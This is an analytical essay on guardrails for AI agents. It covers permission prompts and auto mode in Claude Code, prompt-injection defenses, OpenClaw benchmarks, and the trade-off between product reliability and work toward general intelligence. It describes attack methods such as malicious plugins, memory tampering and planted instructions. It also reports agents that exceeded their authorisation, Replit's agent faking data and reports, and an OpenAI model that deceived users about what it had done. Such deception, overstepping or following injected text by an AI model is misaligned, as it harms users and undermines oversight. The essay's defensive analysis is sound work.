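Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. In March 2026 the company reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives a figure of 97%. A careful reader would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the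 software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. A developer guarding a real database might do better, since the testers had none of their own code at stake. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Even if the true figure is twice as high, this kind of approval step lets most dangerous commands through. By the earlier formula for when review is worthwhile, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of failures is worth about a sixth of one who catches 80%.

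Users approve less readily when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of these plans. Many of those rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach, but they still show that users read the plans. People may therefore pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

Constant permission requests can also lead users to turn off the checks entirely. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, which protects users less than occasional requests that they actually answer.

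Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, has a second model check actions before they run. The agent can read files and edit inside the project folder without this check. For other actions, a fast filter that leans toward blocking decides yes or no, and anything it flags gets a slower review. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

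Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the August experiment. In the March tests it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history. The 52 cases are too few to give a precise rate, but they resemble ordinary accidents more closely than planted commands do.

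Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode beats constant approvals but noted that 11% of the commands it should have blocked still got through. That is a high miss rate for a command that deletes a company's records. He preferred to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic also recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### How experienced users supervise

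Approving each action isn't the only way to supervise an agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study from February, newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the agent's next stop.)

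Anthropic interprets the February figures as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. It concludes that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and the August experiment supports that. But the company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the February figures allow other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Interruptions also often serve purposes other than to prevent harm. Of those Anthropic classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive.

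Watching an agent also works only when harm unfolds slowly enough for someone to stop it. Yue saw her agent deleting emails and still had to run to the computer to stop it. A command that erases a database may finish before its owner can react, so it needs a limit that applies before it runs.

### Reversible actions and backups

Some actions can be made reversible. An agent can move a file to the trash instead of deleting it, or queue a payment for an hour instead of sending it at once. Backups also let the owner undo damage that nobody foresaw. Neither safeguard requires the owner to predict the agent's mistakes or slows the agent much.

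Backups depend on someone noticing the mistake in time. Replit's *Data recovery* says that customers on its Core plan can return a live database to any point in the past seven days. An error that nobody notices until the eighth day is permanent unless the customer has another backup. Restoring also removes good changes, so a shop that goes back to Monday's database loses Tuesday's orders. Customers need help from Replit's support staff to recover the newer data, which is presumably why the company makes them type "restore" before going ahead.

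The agent must not be able to delete the backups as well, and storing them costs money. Backups also can't undo a leak. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, restoring a backup doesn't remove the stranger's copy.

### Separating untrusted text from instructions

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's instructions and text from other sources in the same input. Training reduces the problem, and software around the model can mark suspicious text. Anthropic's auto mode scans web pages, files and other tool results for attempts to redirect the agent. If it finds one, it adds a warning before the model reads the result.

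A warning still leaves the decision to the model that has read the hostile text. In Anthropic's second layer, the model that checks actions sees only the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, not the tool results. If a web page tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to do so, the checker sees an action the user never asked for, and the page's text cannot influence its decision.

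This leaves the checker without some context. When the agent asks to cancel job 123, the checker can't determine whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up. Harmful actions can also look ordinary. Willison gave the example of a malicious add-on whose installation looks like a normal step in testing a program, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could catch it.

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. Nearly all the resistance came from the models, whose training is also a guardrail. The effect of an outer check is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full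 access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's own automatic review.

### Spending limits

Three and a half days into a project, before the deletion, Lemkin found that he owed Replit $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan. He wrote that he wasn't even mad, and expected to spend about $8,000 a month at that rate. A $100 spending limit would have kept the bill down, but it would also have interrupted work he was glad to pay for. A warning at $100 and a stop at a much higher figure would have suited him better.

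Spending is also a poor measure of danger. An agent can spend $600 on harmless experiments, or erase a database with a command that costs less than a cent. Hourly limits on the number of emails, deletions or refunds track damage more closely, but they still allow any action within the limit, even a refund that is $10,000 too large.

### Logs and monitoring

A log records what the agent did, when, and on whose instruction. It doesn't prevent errors by itself, but the owner needs it to tell what to repair. The harness has to write the log, because the agent's own report may be wrong. Lemkin complained that Replit's agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and nobody could have used those to work out what had happened.

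Logs create a risk of their own by collecting passwords and private messages in one place. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in which a harmless request led an agent to read its own log, which contained passwords it could then reveal. On a hardened system related to OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 out of 1 on these tasks and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03. Keeping passwords out of the log would protect users of either model, though it might also omit a detail that an investigator needs.

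Monitoring means that a person or a program reads the record of an agent's actions in time to intervene. It requires staff or another model, which makes its own errors, and it exposes users' work to whoever is watching. Anthropic had Claude classify the February data because privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting the conversations.

### Protections that OpenClaw acquired later

OpenClaw had few of these limits when it became famous. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, a March 2026 paper, called such agents insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, independent action, add-ons and privileged access in one loop. It argued that better model reasoning alone would not secure them.

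OpenClaw's documentation now defines a trust boundary, the line around the people and software that the system treats as equally trusted. Its *Security trust model* supports one boundary per gateway, and that boundary may contain a single user or a team whose members trust each other. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, and ideally separate computers or user accounts. Earlier wording, from around May, described a single-user personal assistant, so the supported use has since grown to include teams.

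By this definition, the February experiment in which twenty researchers tried to trick six agents was outside the supported use. Stating this boundary openly is useful, but it is only an instruction to the owner. It doesn't stop anyone from adding an agent to a group chat full of strangers, much as nothing stopped Replit's agent from breaking the freeze.

OpenClaw has also added a command that audits an installation's settings and can repair some of the problems it finds. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), the notes for an October release, announces full backups, and the documentation has sections on policy as code, guarded upgrades, and rollback and recovery. Policy as code generally means writing an agent's rules in a file that software enforces, so people can review and test them before they take effect. Guarded upgrades are presumably meant to limit the disruption from OpenClaw's frequent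 releases.

OpenClaw's defaults are still permissive. Agents that can send messages may do so across conversations and chat services unless the owner restricts them, and version 2.0 left the sandbox off by default. These defaults make OpenClaw more useful at first, but owners have to limit it themselves, even those who needed help installing it.

### How well hardening resists attacks

*SafeClawBench*, a security test for OpenClaw and similar agents, has 436 adversarial tasks in four groups. One group uses malicious skills and plugins. Another tampers with the agent's memory or settings, so that the effect lasts into later sessions. In a third, ordinary work causes passwords to leak, and in the fourth, a document contains instructions that contradict the user's. The highest attack success rate was 69%. Niu and colleagues describe what is evidently a later version of the test, renamed SafeClawArena,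 with 406 tasks and slightly different figures.

Niu and colleagues tested five models on OpenClaw and two related systems, NemoClaw and SeClaw. NemoClaw separates the gateway from the process that runs tools, while SeClaw adds a sandbox, checks on skills and memory, rollback and several other defences. Each task runs in a fresh copy of the real software containing fake passwords with unique markers. A program then searches nine places where the agent could have leaked the passwords, such as outgoing messages and logs, and checks whether planted instructions persisted or changed what the agent did.

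| Model | Attacks that succeed on OpenClaw | On NemoClaw | On SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

Malicious plugins are the clearest example of why some limits have to be enforced outside the model. They succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was running, because a plugin runs as part of the gateway and the model can't block it. They never succeeded on SeClaw because it doesn't load plugins bundled with skills, which also prevents its users from using legitimate bundled plugins.

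Hardening changed which attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 and reduced the damage, although according to the abstract the model gains almost nothing from it. On SeClaw, 36 fewer malicious-skill attacks succeeded than on OpenClaw, but 32 more attacks succeeded in the other three groups, so the total hardly changed. A second score, which gives more weight to leaks of more sensitive passwords, rose from 0.69 to 0.85, where 1 means fully secure.

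Hardening made Gemini 3.1 Pro more vulnerable to hidden instructions, which succeeded 71% of the time on SeClaw, compared with 58% on OpenClaw. Niu and colleagues attribute this to SeClaw's more rigid tools. On OpenClaw, the model could write a notification in its own words and leave the password out, whereas SeClaw gave it a form and it filled in the fields. A company that adds a guardrail therefore has to test it with the model the company uses.

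Some defences barely worked. SeClaw's checks on memory reduced the attacks they were meant to stop by about one percentage point, and a model that screened incoming text reduced them by six points. Checks on what skills were allowed to do reduced them by 28 points. A buyer comparing products by their lists of security features would not see these differences.

Every task contained an attack, so these percentages aren't the chance that an ordinary user suffers one. They are also for software from March and models that have since had several successors.

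### What companies do

Pan and colleagues have the best evidence on how companies limited agents in 2025. Between April and November they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in use or being piloted. Of those who answered the relevant question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

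Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of work in advance. In one insurance system, the agent always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It can decide how to do each part but not what to do next. Most of the surveyed systems served people who could check the results. About half of the users were the company's own employees, who could catch a mistake before a customer saw it.

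Pan and colleagues conclude that companies deliberately give up some capability to gain control, and that reliability is their main challenge. The step limits have other causes, including slow responses and the difficulty of the problem. The sample came largely from conferences, online courses and professional networks, and it left out projects that had failed. If the failed projects had the same limits, the limits can't explain why the others succeeded.

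In a February study, Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share involving a person is probably below 73%.

Companies were still cautious about agents in 2026. The Indian IT company Infosys and HfS Research surveyed 500 large businesses, according to Business Standard. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. The report concluded that companies' restrictions are holding agents back, rather than the agents' capability. Infosys sells services to companies that want to use AI, so it benefits if they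 see the problem as organisational. The survey can't separate the two explanations, because a company that distrusts its agent's judgement would also restrict its access.

### Whether limits remove the benefit

An agent that asks permission every two minutes needs a person beside it, and the buyer may have wanted that person to do other work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did when it asked for approvals by default. Among business customers, people who adopted auto mode also completed about 25% more code changes, but they chose to adopt it and may already have been more active programmers.

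Anthropic also argues that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Newer models came out over the same period, so staff may have intervened less because Claude Code had improved, rather than the other way around.

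The restricted agents that Pan and colleagues studied were still useful. Interviewed teams reported that agents taking minutes to complete a task were ten times faster than people, and 83% of the surveyed builders who had compared alternatives preferred the agent. This evidence also leaves out failed projects, but it shows that agents can still be beneficial under tight limits.

How much value guardrails add or remove depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at the earlier job, which is worth $50 and costs $2 to run. A limit halves the value of each success, because the work arrives late or incomplete, but caps the cost of a failure at $10. If a failure would otherwise cost $1,000, the limit turns an average loss of $57 per job into a gain of $19.50. If a failure would cost only $10 anyway, the limit reduces the average gain from $42 to $19.50 without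 making failures any less expensive.

In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible. A harness that asked for approval only before those actions would interrupt about one action in 125, and people might actually read requests that rare. But nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where work is unusually easy to undo. An agent that answers customers' emails does something irreversible every time it sends one, so its owner must either read every reply first or accept some bad ones.

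## What developers do differently when they aim at general intelligence

A laboratory can be delighted if its model solves one in ten unsolved mathematics problems, but a company whose agent answers customers' emails needs almost every reply to be right. This difference affects how they train a model, how they test it and when they release it.

### When one success pays for many failures

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted its results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems, which was a major result because they were open research problems.

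Suppose an online shop receives 4,000 refund requests and its agent handles 372 of them correctly. The other 3,628 customers get the wrong amount or nothing at all. Using the earlier figures of $50 gained per success and $2 to run the agent on each request, and assuming each failure loses only $10, the shop loses an average of $6.42 per request and would do better to switch the agent off.

The shop also can't choose its customers, whereas OpenAI could publish what worked and put the rest aside because nobody was waiting for an answer to any particular problem. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. So OpenAI mostly spread its many attempts over different problems rather than making hundreds at each one.

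Failed attempts still cost money. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If failed attempts took as long, each success needed about 32 hours including the failures, which is very little for an advance on an open problem.

Developers can easily leave the number of failures out of such announcements. When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in August, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. At October's success rate, including the failures would raise the cost of each solution to about $21,500. That might still be a bargain, but readers can't calculate the full cost without knowing the number of failures.

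All of this depends on telling good answers from bad ones. If the shop had a free and perfect check on every refund, and passed the bad ones to a clerk before any money moved, even the 9% agent would bring in $2.65 per request. An imperfect check helps much less when the agent is weak. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer but also lets through 10% of the wrong ones. Only about 0.5% of the accepted answers are wrong if the agent is right 95% of the time, but about half are wrong if it is right 9.3% of the time. Developers who rely on rare successes therefore need a reliable check instead of a reliable agent.

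Mathematical work can be checked unusually well because computers can verify proofs written in a programming language such as Lean, which OpenAI used for many of the proofs it published. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind, and to read the papers that have no Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts for errors less than a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

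No tool can check a refund decision the way Lean checks a proof. Software can confirm that the amount matches the order, but it can't easily establish whether the parcel arrived damaged. Much scientific work is also hard to check, since a biologist may wait years to learn whether a drug works. Some services, such as coding with good automatic tests, are easy to check. It matters less whether the work is called research or a service than whether somebody can check the answer before it does harm.

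### Five points of comparison

The table describes tendencies. No developer fits either column completely.

| | Aiming at general intelligence | Aiming at specified work |
|---|---|---|
| What training optimises | Success on a wide range of hard tasks, especially ones with checkable answers | Few and mild failures on the tasks customers will assign |
| What developers measure | The hardest tasks a model can do, and average scores across many fields | Success every time, the worst failures and the cost of review |
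| When a system counts as ready | When it reaches a new level of ability, even if only the laboratory can use it | When its failures on a defined job are rare or contained enough |
| Who bears the cost of failure | Mostly the laboratory, in wasted computing | Mostly customers and third parties, unless the developer compensates them |
| Which dangers developers guard against | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control and research that speeds itself up | Lost files, wrong payments and leaked data |

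In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check solutions automatically. It works less well when success can't be defined exactly or results take a long time to appear, as with choosing what to research next, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

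When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In METR's tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability study, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

The same method can train a model to be reliable if the score includes what reliability requires. A program that checks only whether an agent finished its coding task gives full marks to an agent that also deleted a colleague's notes. The program could subtract points for missing files, but a developer has to anticipate that problem first. A firm that builds for one job can list many such side effects, but a laboratory that trains for thousands of tasks has far more to list.

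**Measurement.** A laboratory measuring its progress toward general intelligence has good reason to look at the hardest task its model can do. A time horizon at 50% success is useful for that, but it is a poor guide for a company that loses $1,000 on each failure. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

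OpenAI published the October results while it was still working on how to release the model responsibly. A laboratory can therefore benefit from a model before the model is ready for customers, by having its own staff supervise it and keep what works. A firm that sells only refund agents earns nothing until shops can trust those agents with money.

OpenAI paid for its model's attempts at the roughly 3,600 problems on which it got nowhere, and mathematicians spent time reading the three faulty manuscripts. When an agent does someone's errands, its mistakes directly affect users and strangers, and the Air Canada case suggests that courts may make the company that deployed the agent pay for at least part of the resulting losses.

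Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires the company to observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it.

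No ordinary business would write such a rule for a refund agent, and the rule would not help someone whose agent had emptied her inbox. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A model that poses little catastrophic risk can still be unfit to handle a customer's payments.

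The two lists of dangers overlap. An agent that goes beyond what its user authorised is a nuisance in an accounts department and potentially a much bigger problem in a laboratory, where insiders reportedly find the strongest models hard to contain. Permission checks and logs help in both.

### Why unreliable agents can still speed up research

AI research is partly a search for ideas that make training more efficient. Suppose an agent proposes 150 changes to a training method, of which 135 are useless and the other 15 each achieve the same result with about 5% less effort. If the gains multiply, the method becomes about twice as efficient (1.05^15 ≈ 2.1), even though the agent was wrong nine times in ten. The laboratory can discard the failed changes and accumulate the gains, whereas a refund agent needs every step to succeed, so its chance of failure grows with each step.

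The check has to be good here too. A 5% improvement is hard to distinguish from chance in a small experiment, and a test that wrongly accepted 10% of the useless ideas would add about 14 bad changes to the 15 good ones. An agent that monitors a large training run, rather than searching for ideas, has to be dependable because a bug can waste weeks of expensive computing.

The most detailed outside look at how much AI helps a laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer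 to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Most of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

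Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the kinds of evidence they covered, so readers know where they have to rely on METR's judgment.

If the estimate is right, the effect on researchers must be larger than a doubling, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through better methods and more training compute. If only the methods have accelerated, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and the computing doesn't grow any faster, the work has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or about four to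 nine times. Cotra arrives at roughly ten times after allowing for easy ideas running out.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold productivity gain, which is close to Cotra's tenfold figure. The agreement is limited evidence, because Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But even half that gain would give a laboratory a strong reason to improve its models for its own use, regardless of what customers wanted.

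METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. People still choose what to try and what to keep. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) cautions that METR drew much of its evidence from tasks with clear answers, and that the results may not carry over to messier work. Models could therefore get much better at tasks that laboratories can check while improving more slowly at the judgment calls that make up many office jobs.

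The assessment could also have produced direct evidence of Anthropic's priorities, because METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computing between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR reached any conclusion. A completed check would have been better evidence of the company's aims than any mission statement, though it wouldn't have shown how much computing went to reliability, since safety research covers much more than that.

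### The case for putting useful work first

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one version of this case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which changed the economy only as businesses and institutions learned to use them. In a later restatement, "A guide to understanding AI as normal technology", they describe a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society, and write that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed".

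Narayanan's slides describe four stages in order: methods such as language models, products such as a code editor with AI built in, early adoption by individuals, and wider adaptation. A laboratory can make great progress on methods while the later stages hardly advance. Reliability is largely a matter for those later stages, because whether an error is tolerable depends on the product and who is using it.

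Both men also worked on the Princeton reliability study, so its results aren't independent support for their view. But outsiders can test part of that view by repeating the study's experiments on newer models.

The mathematics release fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account only loosely. OpenAI produced 372 sets of results without selling the model or waiting for an institution to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI deployed the model itself and that mathematicians still have to absorb the results. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences for that purpose. But the example shows that AI can have a large effect in a field with good checks even when it is too unreliable for routine service.

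The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that benchmarks don't always reflect practical use, that reliability lags behind capability and that adoption in safety-critical fields is slow. But it objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down how much AI will change. The objection is reasonable as far as it goes, because a gap between capability and reliability shows where AI will struggle but doesn't limit what it can do elsewhere.

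Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the researcher Selina Xu were more concerned with attention and money. In a New York Times essay of August 2025, quoted on the blog New Savanna (2025), they worried that Silicon Valley was so taken with general intelligence that it was "bypassing crucial opportunities to use the technology that already exists". They also feared that this would alienate the public and let China get ahead, since China was less concerned with surpassing humans.

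Schmidt was still interested in the larger goal. A month before the essay, *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (Smith, 2025) reported his views on what it would take to achieve superintelligence. The essay is best read as an objection to pursuing that goal exclusively. *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (Semafor, 2025) reported that two analysts made a similar case for practical applications in Foreign Policy that September.

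CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, agreed that pursuing AGI was distracting American companies from practical applications. But it corrected the comparison with China, which pursues both AGI and practical applications. Some leading Chinese scientists think the most likely route to an early form of AGI is AI that works in the physical world, because it can learn continuously from what happens there. If they are right, deploying such AI is also a way to build general intelligence.

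In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain a lasting economic lead more by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany was ahead of the United States in much of the chemical industry, but the United States spread new machine tools more widely, helped by a broad supply of ordinary engineers.

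Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* applies similar reasoning to language models. Once good models are cheap and plentiful, it argues, the advantage moves from whoever builds the best one to whoever uses AI most effectively. Its evidence includes data from the coding tool Cursor, where the most popular model changed nearly every month of 2025. This shows that programmers switch models easily, but a hospital that has spent a year testing one model on its records may be much slower to change.

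Schmidt and Xu, Ding, and the Asia Society mainly discuss what a country should do. Their arguments can justify spending more on adoption, and a country that wants adoption will need agents that people can trust. But these arguments don't show that a laboratory aiming at AGI builds less reliable agents than a firm that isn't.

### The case for general intelligence as the goal

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg have pursued general intelligence since they co-founded DeepMind in 2010. DeepMind long described its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Legg had earlier worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter to formally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition measures intelligence by breadth, so an excellent refund agent that can do nothing else hardly counts as progress.

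Developers also have an economic reason to aim for breadth. Training a leading model is expensive, but a laboratory can use the same model for mathematics, programming and office work. A developer that builds a separate system for each job has to pay for data and training each time. The separate systems may also be worse, because skills a model learns on one kind of work often help with another.

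OpenAI defended its mathematics work by saying that it wanted to push the frontier of human knowledge, and that testing its internal models on mathematics and other sciences would help it develop tools for scientists sooner. Neither goal requires the model to succeed on every attempt, since one good proof in ten tries is still useful to a scientist.

The strongest reason for a laboratory to prioritize AGI is that AI may speed up the development of better AI. None of Ding's historical cases involves a technology that did a large share of its own research and development. If a lead of a few months could grow into a lead of several years, being first would matter more than it did for machine tools. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement),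 Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similarly short timeline from METR's report and expects the result to go very badly.

Those extrapolations assume that the speed-up continues, which one year of data can't establish. Someone who finds them convincing has a reason to join the race and a reason to want it stopped. The disagreement with Ding is largely about whether laboratories will make progress faster than everyone else can adopt the resulting products.

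### Dots and Muse

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working in the background. Each has its own cloud computer and runs on GPT-6 Astra. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and debugging computer systems among their tasks. Meta had promoted its own agent, Muse, the week before.

Dots are the kind of product that needs guardrails, and OpenAI built several. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace for each agent, rules that the user can set, and a separate check before the agent acts. The user also decides what an agent may do without asking. A company that is openly pursuing AGI built these protections, which is evidence that useful agents need guardrails. How well the protections work depends partly on the share of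 bad actions that the check misses, which was 11% for the similar check in Claude Code.

OpenAI's advertising suggests a less cautious approach. *Introducing dots* describes dots as "built to handle everything". A developer concerned only with reliability would more likely have started with a short list of jobs, as Waymo started with a few suburbs.

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried Dots briefly and found them highly capable. One declined a radio interview that clashed with Newton's schedule, answered questions from a bookkeeper and helped with an insurance form by finding the lease and checking city websites. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of Newton's article, mentions no serious failure. A few successful errands are weak evidence of how the agent would do over several hundred.

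A day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it was scrapping a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) calls this a delay, so accounts differ on whether OpenAI dropped the model permanently. Either way, OpenAI withheld the newer model and launched its product on the older one, which suggests that developers aiming at AGI care about more than capability.

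It is harder to say why OpenAI made this decision. An agent that falsely reports success is a serious problem for paying customers, but also for a laboratory that wants to use the model in research, since a false report about an experiment could mislead researchers for weeks. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity may also have contributed. The decision shows that OpenAI puts some value on reliability, but not that product revenue is the reason.

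### Whether product revenue buys reliability

OpenAI sells Dots to paying ChatGPT users, and in December it opened them to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan, Fortune reported. Meta's Muse is free, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg has said the company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions.

An agent's mistakes cost the developer different amounts under these arrangements. If a customer cancels a $20-a-month subscription after a bad mistake, OpenAI loses $240 over the following year. Suppose Meta takes 3% of a $50 purchase. If Muse buys the wrong shoes and the customer returns them, Meta loses $1.50. If the customer doesn't bother to return them, Meta loses nothing. Meta loses more if the customer stops using Muse, so it still has an interest in getting purchases right. But it also wants people to buy more, and an agent that asks for confirmation before every purchase might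 reduce sales.

Neither arrangement does much about failures that the customer doesn't notice or that harm someone else. The Australian gym-goer whose agent removed a stranger from a waiting list might have been pleased with the result. Companies will have a reason to prevent that sort of harm only if the law or other businesses make them pay for it.

There seems to be demand for dependable agents. In a YouGov poll cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, 68% of Americans said they distrusted AI acting on their behalf. The article urges technology companies to respond with products that put security first. But people who say they distrust a product may still use it, and a company might find it cheaper to reassure customers than to build better limits.

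In the same article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that using OpenClaw to sort through his morning email gave him one of his biggest "this is magic AGI moments". Sorting email is ordinary office work, so if Altman takes success at it as a sign of AGI, he sees building a good email agent and approaching general intelligence as partly the same project. At the Dots launch, he also told reporters to expect a mass-market product for billions of people someday. Such a product would need safe defaults far more than one for programmers, because most of its users could not set up their own limits.

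Revenue from Dots subscriptions can fund better permission checks, larger training runs or both, and good permission checks bring in more subscriptions. The claim that reliable products and the race toward general intelligence are separate paths therefore doesn't sort companies well. It better distinguishes activities within a company, since a team searching for proofs can tolerate failures that a team selling an email agent can't.

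To show that either reliability work or the pursuit of general intelligence was taking needed resources from the other, a researcher would need to know how a laboratory divides its staff and computing between them, and which it puts first when a more capable model turns out to be less dependable. The developer of GPT-6.1 Astra faced that choice and put dependability first, at least for the public release. The check on computing that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment would have provided some evidence of how a laboratory divides its resources.

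## How China promoted agents and then restricted them

Governments can also put deployment first, and China is the clearest example. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published the "AI+" plan for bringing AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare and government. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, told The Wire China that "China's core strategy is diffusion of AI models and applications." OpenClaw tested this strategy about seven months after the plan came out.

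### The 70% target

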